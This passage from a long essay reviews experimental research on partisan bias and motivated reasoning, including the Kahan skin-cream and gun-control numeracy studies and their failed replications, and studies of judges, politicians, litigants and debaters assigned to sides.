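When Ditto and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives within each study, the average difference was .009, indistinguishable from zero. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that the researchers who ran those studies had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between left and right. For example, a researcher who only wants to show that bias exists will look for an issue that both sides feel strongly about, such as capital punishment. Averaging over such issues could make the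 two sides look alike even if one were biased on many more issues.

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied that this was speculation, since most psychologists who study the subject are liberals and might just as easily have picked topics that hid liberal bias. The studies covered most of the main disputes in American politics, including abortion, immigration, taxes and health care. Two groups with equally strong preferences also need not be equally biased. If Democrats had judged a policy by its contents while Republicans judged it by the party label, the experiments would have shown the difference.

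Ditto does not claim that these topics were a representative sample of all political opinions, and doubts that anybody could draw one up. The finding of symmetry is therefore limited to the issues that researchers have studied. If it holds more widely, neither side's intellectuals can claim that their politics protect them from partisan bias. In a profession where most people share the same politics, that bias would then cause errors that mostly favor one side.

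Baron and Jost's other objection matters more here because it concerns what the .245 measures. They say that the bias in these experiments is not irrational, since people may reasonably judge new information by what they already believe. They add that the idea of bias makes no sense without some standard of accuracy or consistency.

Ditto answers that Bayes' rule allows a person's prior to affect what she believes after seeing the evidence, but does not specify how she should judge the quality of that evidence. There are independent criteria for judging quality. Someone who judged evidence only by how well it fitted her beliefs could never find out that she was wrong. The meta-analysis therefore counted only judgements of the information itself.

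That rule protects the result less than Ditto suggests, because people with honest priors, like the two readers who started at 80 and 20 percent, can give exactly the ratings that Ditto and colleagues collected without having the closed mind that Ditto describes.

Ditto also asked 401 online workers about findings of this kind. More than 90 percent called each finding bias, and 98 percent did so for the one about grading a study's methods. This shows how people use the word, but Baron and Jost are asking whether that use is right.

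Ditto's better argument comes from three experiments where prior beliefs should hardly matter. In one, people judged whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot was a valid vote, and the mark was the same whichever candidate it favoured. It is hard to see how an honest opinion about the parties could change what counts as a valid mark. In another, people judged how wrong a dirty campaign trick was when one party or the other had used it. In the third, they were told what a protest was supposedly about, then watched a video of it and decided whether the protesters were intimidating people. The overall correlation was .366 for the protest and .194 for the campaign trick. For the ballot, which was tested on 100 people, it was .041, which is close to zero. So there is evidence of bias that prior beliefs cannot easily explain, but it is uneven, and weakest in what is arguably the cleanest test.

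Ditto and colleagues had already conceded in the meta-analysis that research on motivated reasoning faces an "empirical catch-22", the same difficulty that Tappin and colleagues raised about switching a study's conclusion. The meta-analysis's estimate of .245 is therefore best read as the combined effect of wishes and prior beliefs. Celniker and Ditto found effects of both in *Of preferences and priors*, which covers four studies with 4,010 participants.

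In a later review, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) accept that partisans tend to seek out, believe and remember what suits their side, and that both motives and ordinary thinking contribute to this. They recommend that researchers stop trying to settle whether the tendency is irrational and instead find out what predicts it. They would judge political thinking by its consequences for people's well-being and for democratic government. This is a sensible way to study voters, but it doesn't identify persistent error, because a false belief can still benefit the person who holds it.

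### How much of the gap is sincere?

Surveys also show large partisan gaps in answers to factual questions. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites a 1988 survey that asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent under a Republican president. More than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did.

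A 1996 survey suggests a smaller role for partisanship. It asked whether the budget deficit had gone down during Bill Clinton's first term, when it had dropped sharply. Only 25 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats said it had. If the two parties were otherwise equally well informed, partisanship accounts for at most 14 percentage points of the 75 percent of Republicans who didn't give the correct answer. Most of the error on that question was ignorance, which Democrats shared even though the correct answer reflected well on their president.

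Prior and colleagues suspected that many partisans treat a factual question as a chance to support their team. They tested this in two national surveys with questions about matters such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of gas:

- In 2004, 618 people completed the survey. The researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, a dollar for each correct answer.
- In 2008, 1,511 people completed it. A third could earn two dollars for each correct answer. Another third got no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research.

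The questions had time limits to stop people from looking up the answers. Both the money and the message significantly reduced the gap between the parties, by about half according to a draft abstract that the Washington Monthly printed. The message worked even though it gave people no new facts and no financial reason to change their answers. Many of them could apparently give a less partisan answer once someone made clear that they wanted an accurate one.

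Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments sharply reduced the gap in their experiments too. They also paid people for admitting that they did not know, because paying only for correct answers leaves some cheerleading in place. Suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct one earns a dollar, and a respondent has no idea which it is. Every answer is worth 25 cents to her on average, so she loses nothing by choosing the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, choosing the party's answer costs her 5 cents on average. Researchers who pay only for correct answers may therefore overstate how much of the gap is sincere. Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

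Payment does not cleanly divide the partisan gap into insincere answers and real beliefs, however. Bullock and Lenz (2019) caution in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that many respondents have no settled belief to report and make up an answer on the spot. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who does not know the unemployment rate and guesses that it is high because a Republican is president. She isn't lying, and her guess may not even be wishful thinking, since she may sincerely believe that Republicans manage the economy badly. A payment might make her distrust this shortcut, or even overcorrect and guess too low. The gap would then shrink because she had thought harder, and we would learn little about what she believed before.

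Econlib (2013) applied an objection like Kahan's to elections. A single vote almost never decides the result, so a voter, like an unpaid respondent, loses nothing by making a partisan error. This is a good reason to take unpaid answers seriously as a guide to how people vote, but it does not show that people believe those answers.

Nobody has estimated how much of the .245 is cheerleading. Paying people for correct answers can't be applied directly here, because a rating of a study's quality has no correct answer. But cheerleading is unlikely to explain all of it, since Thaler's participants still favoured welcome messages when accuracy improved their chance of a bonus.

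### Do the two sides move apart?

In a series of randomised survey experiments, described in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that people on opposite political sides usually responded to the same information by moving in the same direction, towards what it supported, and by similar amounts. The experimenters gave some people a piece of information and others none, then compared the two groups' opinions separately for each political side. This is a better test than asking people how much their opinions have changed, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did. The gap between the sides stayed about the same, but the fact that both moved suggests that partisan bias is not strong enough to make people reject whatever they dislike.

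This is compatible with the uneven grading in the meta-analysis, since a person may grumble about a study's methods and still learn from it.

Coppock's results count strongly against the idea that unwelcome evidence normally backfires, and they make it hard to argue that most partisans are immune to evidence. They do not rule out a smaller bias. Hill found that people learned less from facts that went against them, even though the two sides' beliefs did not move apart. People can also move in the right direction and still be heavily biased. The partisan who found fault with each minimum-wage study moved from 80 to 67 percent, when a fair reading would have taken him to about 6. If many people discounted evidence that heavily, Coppock should have seen one side move much less than the other, but a mild discount would be harder to detect.

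Parallel movement also cannot show where people's opinions came from. As Little described, people who start from a wishful belief can respond to evidence in the same way as people who reached that belief honestly. Two groups that both started from wishful beliefs could therefore move together in every experiment and remain far apart.

In these experiments, researchers also decide what people read. Ditto points out that two groups can form different beliefs by treating the same information differently or by treating different information the same way. The second can happen because people choose sources they agree with, or because one side's media happen to be less accurate. We can't tell which of these happened just from finding that one side is wrong more often. Someone may weigh everything she reads fairly and still be wrong for years because she never sees the best evidence against her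 view.

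## Do intelligence and expertise reduce the bias or increase it?

Intellectuals tend to be better at reasoning than most of the people in these experiments, and they know far more about their own subjects. Both advantages should help them notice bad arguments, including their own. But Kunda's account suggests that these advantages could also increase the bias, because people who are good at finding justifications should give up fewer of the conclusions they want.

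American opinion surveys fit this fear. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, list many questions on which partisans disagree more if they are better educated, know more science or do better on reasoning tests. They include the causes of climate change, the risks of fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But educated people read more, and much of what they read may come from their own side, so they could end up further apart even if they reason no differently from anyone else. To find out whether ability affects the reasoning itself, researchers have to give everyone the same evidence.

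### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using nine short problems. Each person then saw the results of one invented study. In one version, some patients with a rash had used a new skin cream and others had not:

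| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages. Most people given such a table compare 223 with the 75 beside it, or with the 107 below it, and conclude that the cream works. The first comparison is misleading because most rashes got better even without the cream, and the second because many more patients used the cream than went without. The percentages show that patients who used the cream were less likely to improve.

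Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. For half the participants on each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. This task has an advantage over asking people to rate a study's quality, because the table has a correct reading regardless of what they already believed.

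Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a lot on the skin cream version, which about three quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth answered the gun control version correctly, and there numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. The next table shows how much more likely people who solved seven of the nine numeracy problems were to read the gun control data correctly than people who solved three, in percentage points with 95 percent margins of error.

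| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

As a result, the gap between partisans was wider among the more numerate. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it did not. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

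Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that numerate people reason well only when they dislike the easy answer. A liberal who glances at the table and sees that the ban apparently reduced crime has no reason to look again. If the first glance suggests that the ban increased crime, she looks harder, and if she is numerate she discovers that her first impression was wrong. A less numerate liberal would also like to find the mistake but lacks the skill to do so.

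The experiment is famous, but its estimates are imprecise. The difference between 45 and 25 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be from 4 to 36 points. The margins in the table are also wide enough that numeracy might have helped with unwelcome answers nearly as much as with welcome ones. Nobody had predicted that people with average politics and numeracy would be 26 points better at seeing that a ban had increased crime than at seeing that it had reduced it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants of all political views expected a ban to fail. If so, ordinary expectations affected the answers in an experiment meant to isolate political loyalty.

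Kahan had found a similar pattern in 2013 with a task that involved no data. He gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do, and asked whether it was a good test of open-mindedness. People rated the test more highly when told that their own side did better on it, and Kahan reports that this preference was strongest among those with the highest scores.

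### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but did not find a larger effect among more numerate people. A guest post on Kahan's website, published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters argued that such failures might come from small samples of easily recruited people. That objection was fair, because it takes a large sample to detect an effect that depends on the combination of politics, numeracy and which answer the data support.

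Larger studies have not supported the effect. Emil Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). According to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), the replication had 3,000 participants and did not find that numeracy generally strengthened the influence of ideology. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 people on immigration and found no extra polarisation among the numerate.

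Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 online workers six tables each, on subjects including welfare and Obamacare. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, and numeracy improved accuracy by a similar amount whether or not the answer suited them. This is weaker evidence against Kahan than it looks, because Baker and colleagues, by an oversight, chose numbers for which one of the usual shortcuts always gave the correct answer. Kahan's explanation requires the easy answer to be wrong, so that able people can improve on it by looking again.

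The strongest test so far avoids both problems. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used Kahan's original numbers and a panel chosen at random to represent the American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics (95 percent interval 5.2 to 13.5). Numeracy also made people more accurate, by almost the same amount for welcome and unwelcome answers; the estimated difference was 0.2 percentage points.

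On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original. Participants with below-average numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, while those with above-average numeracy did only 2 points better. That difference could be due to chance. Because the sample was split among five topics, fewer than 500 people had the gun control problem, somewhat fewer than Kahan and colleagues had. The case against the effect therefore depends on all five topics together. Only taxation showed anything like the original result, and that could also be due to chance.

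Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the original finding, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had got mixed results. It is no longer reasonable to cite the experiment as proof that clever people are more partisan in how they read evidence. The more basic finding, that people read a table better when they like the answer, has held up in most of these studies. Prior beliefs, as far as anyone has been able to measure them, do not fully explain it. When Stagnaro and colleagues took into account what people had said beforehand that they thought the policy did, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

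### Politics or expectations?

Prior beliefs can distort how people read such tables even when politics isn't involved. Just before the 2020 election, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. They expected large partisan differences but found none, and they found no sign that numeracy affected partisan bias. Participants still made big mistakes. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. About 86 percent of participants read it as showing that the cough was more common with COVID-19, though half of them had a table that showed the opposite. Few are likely to have had a political reason for that answer. They had probably heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19 and didn't do the arithmetic.

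Yu and Opfer's own experiment, with 1,000 online workers, suggests that expectations might also explain Kahan's original finding. They did not find that numeracy strengthened the effect of political identity, but they did find that it strengthened the effect of what each person had expected the data to show. This held for both gun control and skin cream, and more than half of those asked had thought that a new cream would probably make a rash worse. If numerate people generally rely more on their expectations, Kahan's result could have appeared without any wish to protect a political side.

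Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and some of the data are odd. On the skin cream problem, people were right more often when the table contradicted their expectations (61 percent) than when it agreed with them (37 percent), though people usually do better when data match what they expect. Yu and Opfer's explanation is worth testing but has little support so far.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed participants a table on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism. They then showed it again with one of two kinds of help. Instructions for working out the percentages reduced the ideological bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Both groups saw the problem twice, so repetition cannot explain the difference.

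Much of the bias therefore seems to occur when people avoid a calculation and fall back on what they already think. An epidemiologist would work out the percentages from habit, so her politics would have little effect on how she read this table. But no such calculation settles the difficult questions in her own work, such as whether a study has controlled for the right things, so it is risky to infer from her skill with tables that she will judge research fairly.

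### How far do able people move?

How people assess evidence can differ from how much it changes their beliefs. In another of Kunda's caffeine experiments, from 1987, women who drank a lot of coffee rated the unwelcome research lower but still raised their estimates of their own risk considerably. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand cite this as a reason to measure people's beliefs after they see the evidence, not only their ratings of its quality.

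In one study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. The statements came from fact-checking websites; half favoured each party, and half were true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. Later they estimated the probability again. A TRUE signal is twice as likely when the statement is true as when it is false, so it should double the odds that the statement is true. Someone who began at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, should have moved to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An answer of 80 percent would have been 5 points too high.

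People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to end closer to the probability that Bayes' rule required. The rank correlation between their scores and their average distance from that probability was −0.20. With a measure of distance based on the ratio of the two probabilities, the correlation was only −0.06 and could have been due to chance.

In the political results, high scorers came nearer to the correct figure than low scorers, whether or not the signal favoured their party. Low scorers moved too far when the signal was unwelcome and not far enough when it was welcome. High scorers therefore responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did, which resembles the pattern Kahan described, but here the difference made them more accurate. In a second study, people tended to move too little, and each additional correct answer on the test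 brought them about 1.5 points closer to the correct figure on welcome signals but only about half a point closer on unwelcome ones.

Tappin and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that ability magnifies political bias. By their definition they are right, because the more able participants were no further from the truth on either kind of signal. But the second study does not rule out that ability helps people more with good news than with bad.

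The design also cannot directly test the argument about justifications, because a bare signal of TRUE contains no reasoning to dispute. A clever person might treat that signal fairly and still find several objections to a long paper that reached the same unwelcome conclusion.

### Stanovich on myside bias

The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues, who have studied arguments as well as data, use the term myside bias for judging, producing or testing evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions, whether or not those opinions are political. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. Baker and colleagues describe the evidence for this as considerable. This is surprising because numerate people avoid many other errors, such as letting the wording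 of a choice change their decision.

Many of these studies used university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, and a narrow range of ability can hide a correlation. But the result agrees with what Stagnaro and colleagues found in a national sample, using a different task. Together, these findings suggest that intelligence gives little protection against this bias and does not make it worse.

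If intelligence does not increase bias, the intelligentsia's cleverness is no reason to accept Orwell's belief that they were especially prone to partisan error. He could still be right if they were stronger partisans. Thaler found that stronger partisans treated welcome and unwelcome messages more unequally, and people who write about politics for a living usually care about it more than their readers do. Studies of ability among ordinary people cannot detect this effect.

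Intelligent people also cannot count on noticing their own bias. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich examined the tendency to think oneself less biased than others and found that people with greater cognitive ability were no less subject to it.

### Does training help judges?

Expertise is more than intelligence. A judge, for example, has spent years applying the same methods to similar cases, observed by colleagues who know those methods. Kahan calls the resulting habits of mind professional judgment. They include a trained sense of which features of a problem matter, and he thinks they may protect experts from political bias.

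He and five colleagues tested this in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), an experiment with 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants decided how ambiguous statutes applied to invented cases. The researchers kept the legal question the same and changed politically charged details that should not have affected the decision. In one problem, participants decided whether people who had left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering, and the researchers varied whom the water was for.

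Members of the public reached different verdicts depending on whether the people in the case were on their side, and law students did so nearly as much. Judges and lawyers did not, and they largely agreed with one another whatever their cultural outlook. Law students are presumably as intelligent as practising lawyers, so intelligence can't explain why the lawyers were less biased. Experience could explain it, but so could selection, if people who can't put their politics aside are less likely to stay in legal practice or become judges.

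The same judges and lawyers were as divided as everyone else about the dangers of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan infers that professional judgment protects people from bias only in their own field. This is plausible, and important if true, because commentators spend much of their time on subjects in which they have no training.

But the experiment supports only the claim that expertise protects judges from bias within their field, not the claim that it fails to protect them outside it. On legal questions, the researchers gave the judges evidence and varied what it favoured. On climate change and marijuana, they only asked for opinions, and judges can disagree about marijuana without any of them having handled evidence unfairly. To show that the protection is limited to their field, researchers would have to give judges the same kind of task inside and outside it, such as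 reading a table about sentencing and one about vaccines.

The size of the sample matters as well. Suppose half of the 253 judges received a version of a case that suited their outlook, the other half received one that did not, and verdicts overall split about evenly. The difference between the halves would then have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25/126 + 0.25/127) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. A bias as large as the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found among the public would fall inside that margin. An experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three. If each judge gave two independent verdicts, the chance of detecting it would rise to only a little over half.

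Finding a bias in the public but not in judges also does not prove that judges are less biased. That would require comparing the two groups' gaps directly, and on a single case the margin of error for that comparison would be about 14 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges do not have a large bias on such questions, but they could still have one about as large as the public showed when reading tables.

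Agreement among judges does not show that they were correct, either. Kahan himself points out that experts may converge on a view because their field treats accepting it as a mark of competence. In that case, training would replace errors that divide people by politics with errors that everyone in the profession shares.

### Experts whose field is the dispute

International relations is a harder case than statutory law because its subject matter is political. In *Knowledge in International Relations*, Beattie and Snider compared what professors of the subject and laypeople know about American foreign policy. They asked whether people's factual knowledge is one-sided, which could distort their conclusions even if they reasoned fairly.

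They used signal detection, a method that separates how much people know from which way they lean when unsure. In the usual version, participants judge a mixture of true and false statements. The researcher records the share of true statements they accept (H) and the share of false ones (F), then converts each share to a position z on the bell curve:

knowledge = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to accept = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

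Suppose someone accepts 84 percent of true statements that reflect well on American policy and 50 percent of false ones. For statements that reflect badly on it, she accepts 50 percent of the true and 16 percent of the false. The z values are 1 and 0 in the first case, and 0 and −1 in the second. Her knowledge score is 1 for both kinds of statement, so she is equally good at telling true from false in each. But her reluctance is −0.5 for the flattering statements and 0.5 for the unflattering ones, which means she believes good news about her country more readily than bad. A count of correct answers would not show this, since she gets 67 percent right in each set.

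Beattie and Snider found less bias in the professors' knowledge than in the laypeople's, though some remained. They think training in the subject helped reduce the bias. As with the judges, the comparison can't separate the effect of training from differences between people who become professors and people who don't. It does suggest that someone can know a political subject well and still have a somewhat partisan picture of it.

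Koehler's experiment is less encouraging, because the practising scientists in it favoured reports that agreed with their views even inside their own field. All of them were active in either defending or discrediting parapsychology, the study of abilities such as extrasensory perception. Kahan notes that such a result normally counts as confirmation bias, but adds that these scientists had invested so much in their positions that their professional identities were also at stake. He concludes that training may stop protecting experts once their standing depends on a particular claim being true.

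Experts' personal stake in the answer fits the judges' results better than a simple boundary between questions inside and outside their expertise. A judge's reputation rarely depends on whether leaving water in a desert counts as littering. A scholar known for one theory, however well trained, has a stake like the parapsychologists' whenever she referees a paper about it. But this pattern comes from comparing very different professions in very different experiments, and nobody has yet varied an expert's stake while keeping her training the same.

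### Politicians and attempts to debias them

Elected politicians judge evidence about policy as part of their job and have publicly taken sides, though most are not intellectuals. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information comparing public and private providers of services. As with Kahan's tables, the information had a correct reading, and the politicians were more likely to miss it when it went against their existing views on public and private provision.

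This sample of nearly a thousand politicians is by far the largest of these expert samples, and it provides no evidence that policy experience removes the bias. But some of the politicians may simply have seen what they expected, like the people who misread the table about coughs.

In Baekgaard and colleagues' study, politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they had more information to interpret. The researchers had expected more evidence to help, since at some point it should become too much to explain away. One possible reason for the result is that a larger set of figures takes more work to read, so adding figures would have the opposite effect to printing the percentages in Gustafsson and colleagues' table. A longer report may also give readers more evidence to choose from.

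Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tried a different remedy in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*. They required some politicians to justify their evaluations. This made the politicians rely more on their political attitudes and less on the information, and made them more likely to answer incorrectly. Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians were more resistant to debiasing than members of the public.

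This fits Kunda's guess that extra effort might only produce a better defence of the conclusion people want. But the politicians may also have taken the request for reasons as a cue to argue a case, since their job involves justifying positions, usually to an audience that already knows which side they are on.

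## Does arguing for a side bias the person who argues?

If a request for reasons leads politicians to argue a case, then arguing may itself distort judgement, whatever a person's politics. Such an effect would matter more for intellectuals than for most people, because they argue in public for a living. Watching them at work would not reveal it, because an observer cannot tell whether a columnist who has defended rent control for ten years believes in it because she has defended it so often or believed in it from the start.

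Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people's sides at random. In a large enough group, those who argue for a claim and those who argue against it then start with the same priors and the same politics on average. Random assignment also avoids the fault that Tappin and colleagues found in experiments that switch a study's conclusion, because a coin flip provides no evidence about who is right. Its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of Thaler's messages, so the two groups should still agree on average after learning their sides.

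### Plaintiffs and defendants

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein used this method in a series of bargaining experiments based on a real lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two people read the same 27 pages of case material, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and had half an hour to agree on a payment. Legal fees mounted every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff got the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. That amount was $30,560, but neither of them knew it. Before bargaining, each guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if the guess was close.

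In the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) repeated the exercise with 98 business students. In pairs who received no special instructions, the plaintiff's guess was about $21,800 higher than the defendant's, a gap equal to 71 percent of the actual award. Across the whole experiment, the gap was larger in pairs that did not settle, averaging about $41,800, compared with $6,600 in pairs that did.

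Some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,700, which could easily be due to chance, and 96 percent of these pairs settled, compared with 65 percent of the others. Learning about the bias did not help. People who learned about it expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. Loewenstein told Scientific American that writing an essay on the other side's point of view did not help either.

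In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. They also describe a similar bias in judgments of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. Those negotiators were experienced, but they were not randomly assigned to their sides, so the field study is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment that the role caused the bias.

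### Debating competitions

Competitive debating has both experienced arguers and random sides. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then debated for an hour. The researchers questioned them just before the debate and again just after it. They measured three things:

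- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the EU, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
- **Confidence in the case.** They gave the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Their own skill could not affect those results.
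- **Attitudes.** They divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Accurate answers to the first two kinds of question improved a debater's chance of a cash prize.

After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' factual beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped its case. Their confidence differed by 5.9 points. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their charity donations hardly differed before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because those studies used unusually divisive topics or because journals preferred to publish large effects.

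If a 7.2-point gap is centered on 50 percent, one side is at 53.6 percent and the other at 46.4 percent. Each side has then multiplied the odds of the conclusion that suits it by about 1.15, slightly less than the 1.2 that Thaler's results imply for partisan wishes.

After the debate, the two sides' factual beliefs were still 5.1 points apart, even though debaters could list more arguments for the other side (3.5, up from 2.8). About 80 percent of that gap remained the next day, after at least one unrelated debate. Making the prize ten times larger had no clear effect.

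The same debaters also disagreed along political lines. Before the debate, those whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an hour of argument may correct opinions people arrive with more easily than opinions they have just had to defend. But many debaters had spent that hour arguing against their own politics, which intellectuals rarely have to do.

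Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but about as much in their confidence. Experience may teach people to judge the facts more accurately but still leave them overrating the case built on those facts. However, the researchers did not assign experience at random, so people who are less prone to the bias may stay in debating longer.

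### When people learn their side

Assigning people a side could change their answers by distorting how they read the evidence, or they could read the evidence fairly and then persuade themselves of the position when they defend it. Little and Nunnari tried to distinguish these explanations in two preregistered experiments, published in December 2025, by varying when people learned their side.

Their method rests on a property of Bayes' rule. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication makes no difference to the product:

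prior odds × ratio for A × ratio for B = prior odds × ratio for B × ratio for A

The order in which someone receives two pieces of evidence should not affect her final belief, even if one piece changes what the other means. Suppose she gives a policy a 50 percent chance of working and then reads a report that it works, from a source that is equally likely to be always right or just guessing. She should move to 75 percent. If she then learns that the source is always right, she should move to 100 percent, and if she learns that it guesses, she should return to 50. She would have reached the same figure if she had learned about the source before reading the report.

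If a reader barely takes in an unwelcome fact, she cannot weigh it properly later. Wanting a particular conclusion should therefore distort her judgment more if she already wants it while she reads than if she comes to want it afterwards.

In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari tested the effect of partisan wishes. They asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans how likely they were to vote for each of six real ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants then saw one short argument for or against the proposition, along with the names and parties of two politicians who supported it and two who opposed it, and answered again. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could make it look like a Democratic or a Republican cause without lying. They also randomised whether participants saw the politicians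 or the argument first.

The party labels had a large effect. People were 11.9 points more likely to vote for a measure when their own party's politicians were shown supporting it and the other party's opposing it than when the sides were reversed. Giving them an argument for the measure instead of one against it raised that likelihood by only 5.5 points. Participants also rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when the arguments fitted their initial opinion. Honest people who trust their own party and their own judgement would also show all of these effects.

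The order had no such effect. When the party labels came first, they moved people 0.8 points less, which could be chance, and an increase of much more than one point is unlikely. People were also no better at remembering arguments that agreed with their party's position.

The second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left out the parties. Each participant had to write an argument for or against three propositions, with the side chosen at random, and could win a bonus if it was persuasive. Everyone read four short pieces of information about each proposition. Some knew their side before reading, and others learned it only afterward.

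Those who learned their side after the information were 7.1 points more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than against it. For those who learned their side before the information, the difference was 11.8 points. The extra 4.7 points (standard error 1.3) is the effect of learning their side first, which a Bayesian would not show.

The 7.1-point effect is weaker evidence of bias, because people who have just written an argument for a measure may feel awkward saying they would vote against it. That awkwardness does not obviously explain why learning earlier which side they would argue made a difference. The effects were about half as large when people were paid for correctly estimating how others would vote.

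A very slight bias in which evidence people take in could produce an effect of 4.7 points. Suppose two of the four items double the odds that a measure is good and the other two halve them. A reader who takes in all four equally well stays at 50 percent. A reader who knows she must argue for the measure might take in 84 percent of the helpful items and 76 percent of the unhelpful ones. On average, this raises her odds by 0.16 of a doubling, to a probability of about 53 percent. An opponent with the opposite bias ends at about 47 percent.

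It is less certain what happened while people read. The planned test, of memory, found that people remembered useful items only slightly better, a difference that could have been chance. Two further tests gave more support, but Little and Nunnari chose them after seeing the data. In one, people who knew their side drifted towards it by about 2 points as they read the second, third and fourth items, which would account for roughly half the order effect. In the other, people who had known their side while reading were slightly more likely to use items that suited it in their written argument. The rest of the order effect may have arisen because people who learned their side early moved towards it twice, first when they heard it and again when they wrote.

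Thirty years earlier, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues had found with the motorcycle case that the gap between plaintiffs and defendants was wider when they learned their roles before reading the file rather than after. The difference was about one standard deviation, according to figures compiled by Schwardmann and colleagues. A later replication found roughly half that. The basic result has therefore appeared in different tasks, though its size is unsettled.

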